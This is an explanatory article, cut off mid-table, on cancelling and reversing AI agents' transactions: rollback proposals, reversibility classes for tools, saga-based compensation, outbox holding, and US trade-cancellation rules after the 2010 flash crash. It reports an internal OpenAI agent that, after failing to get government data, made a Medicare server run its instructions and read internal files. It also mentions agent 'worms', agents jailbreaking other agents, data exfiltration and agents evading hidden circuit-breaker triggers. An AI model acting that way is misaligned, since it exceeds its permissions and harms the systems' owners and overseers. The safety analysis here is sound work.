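# Cancelling and reversing transactions as a way to undo AI agent errors

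## How transactions are undone, and the proposal to do it for AI agents

Exchanges, banks and card networks sometimes undo a transaction after both sides have agreed to it. An exchange can declare a mistaken trade void, and a card network can take a payment back from a shop. AI agents, which are AI systems that act for a person or firm by, for example, buying, paying or changing files, have begun to make transactions too. When an agent makes a mistake, another party may already have relied on it. One possible remedy is a hub, a central body that handles transactions between many agents and can record, stop or reverse them.

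A manufacturer might let its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on spare parts. The agent places a $12,000 order with a supplier's sales agent for forty cooling-line valves, but they have the wrong thread and do not fit. Nobody hijacked the agent, the price was ordinary, the order was within the agent's limit, and the supplier sent exactly what the agent ordered. The manufacturer would still like to undo the purchase, and its options depend on how far the purchase has gone.

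### From agreement to finality

When the two agents have accepted the terms, nothing has been exchanged yet. A hub could deal with the error at this stage by cancelling the trade, which means declaring it void, as if the parties had never made it. Traders call this "busting" or "breaking" a trade. Cancelling costs little at this point, unless the supplier has already turned away another buyer.

Next comes clearing, in which the parties, or a body acting for them, work out who owes what to whom. On many exchanges a clearing house does this, standing between buyer and seller and guaranteeing that each is paid. A trade can still be cancelled during clearing, but this is more disruptive because a clearing house often nets many trades into a single sum per participant. If it removes one trade, it has to recalculate what the participants owe.

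At settlement, the money and the goods change hands. After that, voiding the valve order does not bring back the $12,000. Recovering the money requires a reversal, a new transaction that returns what the earlier one transferred. A refund is a reversal that the seller makes. A chargeback is a reversal that the buyer's bank starts through the card network, whether or not the seller agrees.

Some effects of a transaction cannot be reversed. If an engineer forced one of the valves into place and the line flooded, a refund pays for the valve but not for the flood damage. If the supplier cut the valves to order, returning them leaves it with forty valves that it cannot sell. The remedy in these cases is compensation, an action or payment that makes up for an effect that nobody can reverse exactly. The supplier might owe the buyer for the leak, or the buyer might owe the supplier for the unsellable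 valves.

Finality is the point after which the system that processed a transaction can no longer undo it. The time between the transaction and its finality is the reversal window. After finality, the buyer and seller can still agree on a refund or go to court.

*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing agents' transactions, gives an exact rule for when a clearing decision becomes final. The decision is provisional until four conditions hold at once. The evidence behind it must be strong enough for the obligation in question, confidence in the verdict must reach a set minimum, no conflict between the verifiers may remain unresolved, and the appeal period must have ended. The last condition is written t ≥ t_emit + τ_a, where t_emit is the time of the decision and τ_a is the length of the appeal period. Until all four hold, any system that has paid out on the decision must be able to reverse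 the payment. The appeal period is therefore the minimum time a payment stays reversible, and an unresolved conflict can extend that time. The rule might not catch the valve error, because verifiers that compare the delivery with the order would find that the two match.

AI researchers mostly call all of this rollback. In computing, the word means returning a system to an earlier recorded state, but in writing on agents it has become the general term for undoing what an agent did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, separates three operations that go by the name: reverting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task of several steps, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey had any rollback mechanism, and fewer still had one for outside effects.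 In the manufacturer's case, correcting the part number in the agent's memory prevents the next wrong order but does not undo the first.

The technical work on undoing agents' tasks borrows from databases. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems, both built on the idea of a "saga", a long transaction made of steps that each have a compensating step. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it sets up a workflow, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions its agents have taken, and an "undo agent" works back through the stack when a measure of severity shows that the situation has worsened. This suits a firm repairing its own servers better than it suits the valve purchase, because the manufacturer's stack does not cover the supplier's bank balance and inventory. As Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?*, an agent's permission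 to use a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

### Stopping is different from undoing

A halt stops new transactions, but removing the effect of completed ones takes a reversal, which does not by itself prevent further transactions. On an exchange, a halt is called a trading halt, and a circuit breaker is a rule that triggers one automatically, for instance when prices move too far too quickly. In the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within an afternoon, a halt could limit the number of trades at absurd prices but could not undo those already made.

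Pausing an AI agent stops new requests but doesn't cancel those it has already sent, which is easy to overlook because pausing feels like dealing with the problem. In the opening case of *TrustBound* (2026), a travel business uses an agent to book a hotel. The agent requests a $200 payment, and the business's payment service authorises it and sends it to the payment provider but receives no reply. The business then pauses the agent for review. The payment may still be waiting in the provider's queue and may complete minutes later, or it may have completed already, with only the reply lost.

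The business now has to find out which payments happened and whether any more can still be made under the authority it granted earlier. A hub would need to know both before reversing anything. If it took back $200 from the hotel for a payment that never went through, it would add a second error to the first. If it found no payment and closed the case while the request was still in the queue, the mistaken payment would go through afterwards.

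### Chan and colleagues' rollback proposal

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that the ability to undo agents' actions should be shared infrastructure. They reason that training an agent to behave well does not settle how agents from different makers will deal with one another. Systems outside the agents are therefore also needed, just as road safety requires traffic lights as well as driving lessons. The paper discusses rollbacks alongside other infrastructure, such as identity for agents and incident reporting. Rollback infrastructure consists of a mechanism that voids or undoes an action and an interface through which someone can carry out or request a rollback.

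Under the proposal, reversing an agent's transactions has three functions. The most obvious is to undo unintended actions when an agent malfunctions or an attacker hijacks it. Incorrect payments are a good example. The proposal also gives the example of an agent that leaks sensitive information, but this is a poor fit because people who have read a leaked file still know its contents after it is deleted.

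Rollbacks could also limit contagion. Agents that exchange messages can spread a "worm", a text or image that takes over each agent that reads it and makes that agent send it on. This is a small example of a cascade, in which one error or failure causes others among connected participants. The channel's administrators could unsend or take down the message carrying the worm, which would protect agents that have not yet read it. Anything the infected agents have already bought, sent or deleted would have to be dealt with separately.

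The last function is to allow deals that the parties would otherwise refuse. Two users might let their agents trade on the condition that the trade is reversed if an independent third party, perhaps an automatic monitor, finds that one agent "jailbroke" the other (manipulated it into ignoring its own rules). Of the three functions, this comes closest to a hub with the power to cancel trades. It is also the easiest to defend, because both sides know the condition before they trade and can account for it in the price. Reversing trades on grounds nobody had agreed to beforehand is much harder to defend.

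Chan and colleagues acknowledge several limits to rollbacks. Some actions are practically impossible to undo, such as physical harm by an agent that controls a robot, and for these they prefer prevention or compensation. Sellers may resist because they cannot forecast demand if orders are cancelled at unpredictable rates. Governments could intervene, as the United States did when it gave cardholders a legal right to dispute fraudulent charges. Reviewing rollback requests also takes human or AI labour. Finally, rollbacks could create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. Developers might build weaker oversight, and users might watch their agents less closely, if a rollback were always available. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms as one way to address this.

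A footnote in the proposal leaves the conditions under which someone should undo a decision as "a separate question", and adds that rollback mechanisms only provide flexibility. Setting those conditions is most of what an exchange would have to do, because a power to cancel without a rule for using it leaves every trade in doubt. The proposal also lists rollbacks among the tools that are useful immediately, even if few others adopt them. This is true of a firm's internal records, as in the proposal's example of a company that reverses an agent's mistaken change to staff pay. It is much less true of a purchase, where the other side, or an intermediary with power over both sides, has to take part. The proposal outlines work to be done, and its support comes from analogy with banks that void fraudulent payments and social media companies that take down posts.

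### Proposals built on halts and delays

Other researchers put more emphasis on slowing agents down. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that very general AI capabilities first appear in a network of specialised agents that trade services. To control such a network, they propose markets that have circuit breakers and are connected to the wider economy only through monitored channels. Triggers for the circuit breakers would include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools.

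The market responds in tiers, from raising transaction costs for particular fast-moving agents or limiting how often they can make requests, to pausing all non-essential activity. After a halt, analysts classify the anomaly and, if necessary, contain it before full operation resumes. Tomašev and colleagues also want to keep the exact triggers hidden, since capable agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. Secrecy is sensible for a halt but would be awkward for a cancellation rule, because traders need to know in advance which of their trades might be cancelled.

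They do not propose reversing completed transactions. Their closest proposal is a bond that an agent deposits before taking on high-consequence work. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the agent loses the bond, and the money goes to the harmed party or to an insurance pool. This compensates for harm instead of undoing the transaction, and because the bond pays out only on a finding of fault, the harmed party would get nothing after an honest mistake. They also suggest using smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, to withhold payment if the result fails a check. The check happens before settlement, so there is no payment to reverse.

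Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend both slowing or halting market activity and reversing transactions in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Against sudden swings, such as thousands of shopping agents switching to the same energy supplier within minutes, they recommend compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, along with tiered circuit breakers. For deals between firms, they suggest cancellation periods for high-value commitments, with arbitrators and standards of evidence named in advance, and "clearance periods" in which the person or firm behind an agent can step in before a transaction clears.

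Their example resembles the valve purchase. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, notices during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company cannot reverse the deal alone, because it does not control the seller, which may already be shipping goods or committing its own subcontractors. The company's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. If the agent had checked its authority again just before closing the deal, it would have avoided the error, and a cooling-off period would have let the company withdraw.

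A compulsory delay and a cooling-off period both give people time to catch an error. A correction made during the delay disturbs nobody because there is no deal yet, but a cooling-off period applies to a deal that one side may still leave, so the other side has to decide whether to start work on it. Reid and colleagues describe their cancellation window as a limited time in which a commitment can be reversed before it becomes an enforceable obligation. They concede that contesting a deal this way works only at human speed. Agents that trade in seconds could make a long chain of further deals that depend on the first while a person is still reading the alert.

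### What exists now

No hub today has a general power to reverse agents' transactions. Reid and colleagues, writing in August 2026, found that the separate pieces are well understood. Financial markets have circuit breakers, and software registries can withdraw a bad release. But nobody has built a version that works across platforms. Registries with different operators would have to coordinate rollback, no standards body has brought those operators together to do it, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's business.

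Card payments are the closest existing equivalent to an undo for AI agents' purchases. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase, and card networks already have chargebacks. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) treats the chargeback as the existing "undo" for an agent that buys the wrong item or pays an unacceptable price, and describes current practice as robust. But the conditions it gives are narrower. The bank can often return the money if the customer believes that the agent acted outside its authority or if the seller does not honour the deal, and the valve order meets neither condition.

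A bank may be unable to tell when a shopping agent has exceeded its instructions, because it may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS reported in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) from the annual conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), payment protocols for agents sign the transaction but not the decision that led to it. A dispute can therefore depend on what the merchant's website showed the agent, and the agent's own record may be the only evidence. A hub would have the same problem unless it stored the instructions along with the payments.

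The hub would also face questions that card networks can mostly leave to others. Suppose the supplier spent the $12,000 on steel an hour after it arrived, and the steel merchant's agent then spent it again. If the hub reverses the valve order, it has to decide whether the later deals stand and who covers the missing money. A careless reversal could start the kind of cascade that reversals are meant to stop. A long reversal window gives people time to notice errors, but it also keeps every honest seller waiting to know whether a sale is final. Participants have to trust whoever can reverse their trades, and that trust is easily lost, as the London Metal Exchange found in March 2022 when it cancelled a morning of nickel trades. And if the manufacturer can return the valves at the supplier's expense, it has little reason to make its agent check the thread next time.

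## Sorting agent actions by whether they can be undone

Some agent actions are easier for a hub to undo than others, and some cannot be undone at all. If the hub holds the accounts of both the manufacturer and the valve supplier, it can move the $12,000 back with two ledger entries. Returning the forty valves requires a courier and a supplier willing to accept them. If the purchasing agent also emailed the manufacturer's maintenance plans to the supplier, no procedure can make the supplier's staff forget them. The hub's designer has to separate these cases before writing any rule about reversals. Preferably, software should be able to check which case applies before an agent acts, while a person can still stop the action.

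### Five classes of reversibility

Agents act by calling tools, which are programs that do things such as edit a file or issue a refund. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi proposed sorting these calls into five classes according to what recovery would take.

| Class | What recovery takes | What the agent may do by default |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
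| R1, restorable | The agent puts back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the user accepts, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask first, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort; the class also covers changes to access, passwords and physical things | Ask every time |
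| R4, irreversible | Nothing works: the call disclosed information, destroyed something for good or had another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without explicit permission |

The same tool can fall into different classes depending on what the agent asks it to do. An order for standard valves from a supplier with a fixed restocking fee would be R2, but it would be R3 if the buyer had to phone the supplier and negotiate a return. A call with several effects takes the class of the one that is hardest to undo, and an unrecognised tool counts as R4.

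R1 requires exact restoration, which depends on three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party that acted must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's involvement. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of past actions can meet the first condition but not the other two.

The manufacturer can prove what its bank balance was before the valve order, but it cannot take money out of the supplier's account. A hub with power over both accounts could, but it could not change the fact that the supplier has seen the order and may have started packing it. Read strictly, the condition about outsiders excludes almost every completed trade from R1, because every trade involves another party. For most purchases, a hub can aim for R2, an outcome that both sides accept as close enough.

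To see how common each class is, Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, 31 are restorable, 18 are compensable, 39 are hard to recover from and 115 are irreversible. So more than half of the tools that change anything are irreversible, and only about one in seven allows exact restoration. These figures count the tools available, not how often agents use them, and the labels are drafts that the team wrote with AI help.

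To check the labels, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The other two, both from the payments company Stripe, went unrated because too little evidence was available on how they work. The rating matched the label for 75 tools, was more severe for 67 and was milder for six. Most of the mismatches involved tools labelled as recoverable. Only one of the 31 tools labelled R1 received the same rating from Sufi, compared with 30 of the 34 labelled R4. It seems easier to recognise an irreversible action than to be sure that an undo works. This is weak evidence, though, since Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI system. The pair do not present the match rate as a measure of accuracy.

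The scheme did not reduce the number of interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted how often their policy would have required approval. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have done so 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a cruder policy that requires approval for every change. It did better on attacks. In the 29 runs where they could tie an attacker's success to a particular action, their policy would have required approval for that action in all 29, and the cruder policy in 18. That difference came entirely from one rule, under which any call that could send data out becomes R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

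A hub handling thousands of purchases an hour could not ask a person about each one, so it would have to rely on pre-approved budgets for R2. It would also need to know which purchases are R2, and it can't determine that from the labels tool makers attach today. MCP lets a maker mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but it has no standard hint for marking that another tool can compensate for its effect.

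*POLAR* replaces classes with a score between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse scores w, the confidence of the person who catalogued it. An action that can only be compensated scores w × (1 − loss), where loss is a weight representing something like a cancellation fee. Irreversible actions and effects on the outside world score zero. A chain of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one outgoing message reduces the chain's score to zero. In the main tests, the system refused any call scoring below 0.80. If w is 1, a booking with a loss weight of 0.1 would pass at 0.9, and one with a loss weight of 0.3 would fail at 0.7.

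Refusing every action that lacks an undo path can lower task scores. *POLAR* raised the average score in eight of 18 combinations of model and task area. It helped four of six models with airline bookings, but one of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. The tests measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, so some of the refusals that lowered scores may have made the agents safer. The results still suggest that a hub should use reversibility to decide how much checking a transaction needs, and not as a simple test of whether to allow it.

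### Restoring the old state can destroy later work

Undoing an agent's action can destroy later work even when the earlier state was completely saved. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after a colleague had edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's edit in all four test files. The second method restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit, so it left both edits in place. The third method, a merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and it removed only the agent's edit. When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

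The database tests produced a failure that is harder to notice. An agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database matched its original state, so a check comparing the two states would have passed even though the user's row was gone. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, the obvious undo command removes the most recent change. When a colleague had saved a change after the agent, the command removed the colleague's change from the current history and kept the agent's.

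One method worked when somebody had saved the old value. It restored a database entry only if the entry still held the value the agent had written. Changes to other entries did not prevent this, but if someone had since changed the same entry, the undo did nothing.

This is a strong reason for a hub to correct single entries and never restore the whole ledger to an earlier state. If the hub discovered at noon that the valve order at ten o'clock was a mistake, restoring the ledger to that time would also erase two hours of honest trades. A conditional correction would leave those trades in place, but it would stop if a later purchase had already changed the supplier's balance. The hub would then need a rule for trades that relied on the mistaken order.

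Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results do not show how often such damage happens. All the files and databases were artificial, and the later edits came one after another, never while the undo was running. In a busy market, new transactions would arrive during the reversal. The tests also involved no money and no second firm with its own interests.

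### Sagas

Most purchases by agents are part of a longer task, and a late failure can make the earlier steps useless. The saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987, handles such failures by running a compensating action for each completed step, starting with the latest.

Suppose an agent is booking a trip. It buys a $600 flight, and the compensating action is to cancel the ticket, for which the airline keeps a $75 fee. It then reserves a hotel room for $400, which it can cancel for free. When it tries to rent a car, none is available. The saga cancels the hotel first and then the flight, and the traveller gets back $925 of the $1,000.

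The order of cancellation matters because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. The agent chose the hotel dates to fit the flight. If it cancels the flight first and the hotel cancellation then fails, the traveller has a hotel room but no way to get there. If it cancels the hotel first and the flight cancellation then fails, the traveller still has a usable ticket, and the agent can look for another room.

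A saga compensates for the flight purchase but does not restore the original state, because the traveller still loses $75. The flight is in class R2, since the agent could know the fee before buying. If the agent reserves the car and the hotel first and buys the flight last, finding no car available costs the traveller nothing. But the steps of a saga are visible to others as soon as they happen, so the hotel may have turned away another guest while it held the room, and the traveller's agent has no compensating action for that guest.

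A saga also needs something to trigger its compensating actions. The missing car is an obvious failure, but every step of the valve purchase succeeded, so a system that waits for an error message would never have started those actions.

### Sagas for AI agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the method to tasks that several agents carry out together. The system records which steps depend on which others, and under what conditions, so that it can determine which steps to compensate after a failure. Separate validation agents check the results, because a model working on a long task can lose track of the conditions it started with.

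Chang and Geng's experiments from March 2025 show how a model can lose track of a plan's conditions. In one test, the model had to plan a family dinner so that everyone was home by 6 p.m. and somebody was always in the house while the turkey was in the oven. When one traveller's flight was three hours late, Claude 3.7 produced a new plan that left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and moved dinner to 6:30, all of which the instructions ruled out. Chang and Geng's remedy was to store the conditions and everyone's last known position outside the model and replan from that saved state. The test is relevant to reversals because an agent that loses track of a booking will not cancel it, but it measured consistent planning and involved no payments to recover, and the models are now far out of date.

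SagaLLM leaves much of the recovery to a language model, including the choice of compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) moves most of this work into ordinary software. RAC sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log and compensates each completed call, using logged details such as the booking reference. A developer can specify which tool undoes which, or the tool's maker can include this in the tool's MCP description, for instance by naming "cancel_flight" as the counterpart of "book_flight". RAC uses a language model to find the counterpart only if both are missing.

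On simulated customer-service tasks, agents with RAC succeeded in 97% of airline cases and 99% of telecom cases, compared with 82% and 45% for the same kind of agent without it. SagaLLM did about as well, with 97% and 100%. An agent could also succeed by declining a task and leaving no side effects, so these figures do not measure how often reversals succeeded.

In a harder test, closer to what a hub would face, the agent had to book flights for three people, then cancel the first two bookings after the third was made to fail. RAC managed this in two of three attempts, SagaLLM in one and the plain agent in none. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a more capable model, every system failed all three attempts. The ranking means little with so few attempts, and they had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could run it. But no system reliably cancelled even two simulated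 bookings.

Agents can also undo too much. On a scheduling task in which machines broke down permanently, Perera and colleagues ran SagaLLM without its usual limits. It went through ten rounds of planning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. In a simulation this wastes computing time, but on a live market each compensation could be a cancellation that a seller has to process. A hub would therefore need to limit how many reversals one agent can start.

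RAC has two weaknesses that matter more between firms than within one. It cannot undo only part of a task, so it cancels the whole task when it cannot work around a failure. It also assumes that a tool has no side effects if it finds no compensating action for it. Perera and colleagues chose this default because many harmless operations, such as printing a line of text, have no opposite, and stopping at each would make the system unusable. But the default also treats an email to a competitor as harmless. The rule in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme is safer for a hub because it treats an unknown action as irreversible until someone shows otherwise.

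### When the undo itself goes wrong

A compensating action is a transaction too, so it can fail. If the hotel does not answer a cancellation request, the agent has the same problem as the travel business with its unanswered $200 payment. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent can safely do in this position.

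Much depends on guarantees from the other firm's system, which the agent's own records cannot replace. If each request carries a fixed key and the hotel ignores repeats with the same key, the agent can safely ask again until the key expires. If a status query returns "no cancellation found", the hotel may still be processing the request. The agent can conclude that the request failed only if the hotel also guarantees a maximum time within which any accepted request takes effect.

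Zhu and colleagues tested two language models on 58 simulated cases of this kind. The models reached a provably safe completion in 30 cases when a planning program advised them on the next step, and in nine when they had the same evidence but no advice. Even with advice, the system could not certify a safe completion in almost half of the cases. Anyone running a hub that promises reversals should expect some that the hub can neither complete nor rule out, and needs people who can take those over.

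### Holding effects back until the task is checked

A transaction is easiest to undo before it has been sent. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, a system that treats an agent's whole task as one unit. The agent changes files in a private copy, while messages, payments and other external actions wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the task as a whole. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and sends the contents of the outbox. Otherwise, it discards both.

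Checking the whole task can expose errors that checking each step separately would miss. In one example, an agent investigating a computer failure reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to the team. Reading logs and sending messages are both routine, but together they may send the key to people who should not have it. Cordon tracks which sources each result came from, so it can detect this before the message is sent.

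Chen and colleagues wrote 45 tasks that each contained a risk of this sort. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as checks on individual tool calls and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The team designed both the tasks and the system, so the perfect score shows that the method works on the risks it targets but is little evidence of how it handles others. When a person approved every risky task, the average time rose from about 26 to 31 seconds. Agents did as well on ordinary tasks with Cordon as without it.

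Cordon also restored local files well enough for the agent to continue correctly in all 15 trials of undoing a failed step. A standard Git command for restoring files left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could not continue in any trial. These results concern files that Cordon controls. Once Cordon has released a message or payment, it can only keep a record for auditors and help to arrange compensation.

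Holding effects back has further limits for purchases. Prices change and rooms sell out while an order sits in the outbox. An agent that needs the airline's confirmation before choosing a hotel cannot leave both bookings in the outbox until the end. The check also catches only errors that its rules cover. Cordon's rules cover leaked secrets, untrusted instructions, excessive authority and mass deletion, and the valve order would pass all of them. Someone would have to add a rule that compares the valve's thread with the machine it is meant for.

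### Why effects on the outside world are the hardest

Little research on agents addresses this part of the problem. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works and calls rollback the "rarest capability" in the life cycle of an agent's stored information. The survey's sample is selective, so the share is a rough guide to the field.

Effects on the outside world are harder to undo than errors in an agent's memory because no single party controls them. A developer owns the agent's memory and can replace it with an earlier copy. But a half-finished purchase is also recorded by the seller, the bank and perhaps a delivery firm, and each would have to make its own correction. If someone has learned something as a result of the agent's action, correcting records can't undo that.

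Reversal can achieve little in a case like the June 2026 breach of an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government institute. It then found a way to make the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything.

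The agency that runs Medicare can delete the test file and repair the flaw, but it cannot undo the agent's reading of its files. Reading the files did not change them, so restoring the server from a backup would not remove what the agent had learned. OpenAI could delete its copies, but the agency would have to trust that it had deleted them all. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not write to the agency until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. The delay made matters worse because, until then, the agency had no warning from OpenAI that it should change the settings the agent had read.

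The breach also exposes a gap in sorting actions by what they change. Waghmare and Sufi's registry labels a tool that fetches web pages R0, yet a request to a web page can carry instructions to a badly protected server. Their rule about sending data out after reading it would catch some such requests, but only if the agent's operator had switched it on. A transaction hub would not have detected the breach, because it involved no purchase or agreement. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator and "significant penalties", which may deter another breach but would not undo this one.

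### What a hub could reverse

A hub acting alone can reverse only what is on its own books, including balances in accounts it holds, unsettled orders, deposits, and spending permissions it has issued to agents. The hub has a full record of these, and its membership rules can give it the authority to change them. Its power is greatest before settlement or while it holds the buyer's money in escrow. If the supplier has already moved the $12,000 to an outside bank, the hub can record a debt in its ledger but cannot retrieve the money.

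Undoing a purchase of goods, a hotel booking or an entry in another firm's computers requires the counterparty's cooperation. A hub can order a member to take back forty valves and fine it for refusing, but the member's staff still have to unpack and restock them. The hub can make this easier through its membership conditions. It could require each seller to publish, for every type of order, the action that undoes it, the fee and the deadline. Sellers could also have to accept repeated requests under a fixed key and guarantee a time after which their answer to a status query is final. The manufacturer's agent would then know before buying what a return would cost, and the order would be R2. Without such terms the order is R3, and the manufacturer has to arrange the return by phone.

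For everything else, the hub can only arrange compensation. If the supplier cut the valves to order, the hub can transfer a reasonable sum, their cost minus their scrap value. Flood damage takes longer to assess, but repair bills provide a starting point. The leaked maintenance plans have no such price, and the manufacturer may never find out who has read them. The hub's only good opportunity to stop a message like that is while it is still in an outbox.

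## Setting the threshold for an error: US stock-market rules after the 2010 flash crash

A hub with the power to reverse the valve order would still have to decide whether the order was a mistake. The manufacturer would say it was, but so might a buyer who had found a cheaper supplier an hour later. The hub therefore needs a test that both sides can know before they trade and that doesn't depend on what the buyer says afterwards. US stock exchanges have a detailed test of this kind. They can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price is too far from a reference price, usually the price of the last sale before it. In May 2010, they had to set the allowed difference after the trades had happened.

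### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Share prices fell for much of the day, partly because of worries about Greek government debt, and then collapsed. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost 573 points, about 5.5% of its value, between 2:42 and 2:47 p.m., then regained 543 points in roughly the next minute and a half (Schapiro, 2010, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*). Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, thought the speed of the recovery pointed to a temporary lack of buyers rather than a real change in what the companies were worth.

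Some shares fell much further. Bids for Accenture, a consulting firm, dropped from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of the SEC and the futures-market regulator, the CFTC. The one-cent bids were "stub quotes", prices so extreme that the firms posting them never expected a trade. Some trading firms have to offer both a buying and a selling price at all times, and they could use stub quotes to meet this duty. When ordinary buyers withdrew, automatic sell orders reached the stub quotes. The reverse seems to have happened to shares in Sotheby's, the auction house, which traded at about $32 at 2 p.m. and briefly at almost $100,000 at 2:57.

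As the markets closed, officials from the exchanges agreed on a common standard. They would cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60% or more away from the last trade at or before 2:40. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. Of these, 227 were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets and trade like shares. The shares in the cancelled trades were worth $212 million at their 2:40 prices. The cancellations affected about one in 400 of the trades made in those 20 minutes.

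### A threshold chosen afterwards

Until 2009, some exchanges cancelled trades by a numerical threshold and others relied more on the judgement of officials, so the outcome could depend on where a trade took place. Seven months before the crash, the SEC (2009) approved common thresholds for the exchanges. An exchange could consider cancelling a trade only if its price differed from the last sale by more than 10% for shares under $25, 5% for shares between $25 and $50, or 3% for shares over $50.

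These percentages were minimums. An exchange could not cancel a trade priced closer to the last sale, but it could choose a higher threshold. The CFTC and SEC noted that the exchanges typically used 10% to 20% for errors involving one or a few securities. On 6 May, the exchanges settled on 60%.

When the SEC (2010) approved new rules that September, it found that traders could not follow how the exchanges had reached this figure, and that this had added to the confusion. Someone who bought at 2:50 p.m. had no way to know whether the exchanges would cancel trades 10%, 30% or 60% away from the earlier price. BATS, one of the exchanges, told the SEC that agreeing on the percentage had delayed the announcement of the cancellations.

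Suppose a share traded at $50 at 2:40 p.m. and two investors each sold 1,000 shares in the panic ten minutes later. One got $20.50 a share, 59% below the earlier price, so the sale stood and the investor lost $29,500 compared with the 2:40 price. The other got $20 a share, exactly 60% below, so the exchange cancelled the sale and the investor still owned the shares when the price recovered.

Many real sellers traded at prices that missed the exchanges' cutoff for cancellation. The CFTC and SEC counted 1,682 trades in those 20 minutes at prices between 50% and 60% below the 2:40 price, and about 87,000 at prices between 10% and 60% below it. The rules allowed the exchanges to cancel these trades too, because the minimum threshold for an event involving five or more securities was 10%.

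Any threshold will treat some nearly identical trades differently, but new rules could let traders know the threshold in advance. A seller could then refuse to go below a certain price, and a buyer could judge whether a bargain was likely to stand. Uncertainty about cancellations may also have kept buyers out of the market when they were most needed. Some firms' trading systems shut down automatically during the crash. In deciding what to do next, the firms considered, among other things, the chance that exchanges would cancel their trades, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the final official report.

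### The rules of September 2010

The new rules removed most of the exchanges' discretion over the threshold. For an isolated mistake, the broker that made it had to ask the exchange for a review within 30 minutes of the trade, as Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011) explains. If five or more stocks had suspect trades within five minutes, the exchange had to start the review itself, generally acting within 30 minutes of detecting the problem.

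The exchange then compared the trade's price with a reference price, normally the last sale on any US exchange before the trade. In an event involving 20 or more stocks, that sale might already be part of the collapse, so the exchanges could jointly choose to use prices from an earlier moment. The difference needed for cancellation depended on the share price and the number of stocks affected.

| Stocks with suspect trades | Share price | Distance from the reference price |
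|---|---|---|
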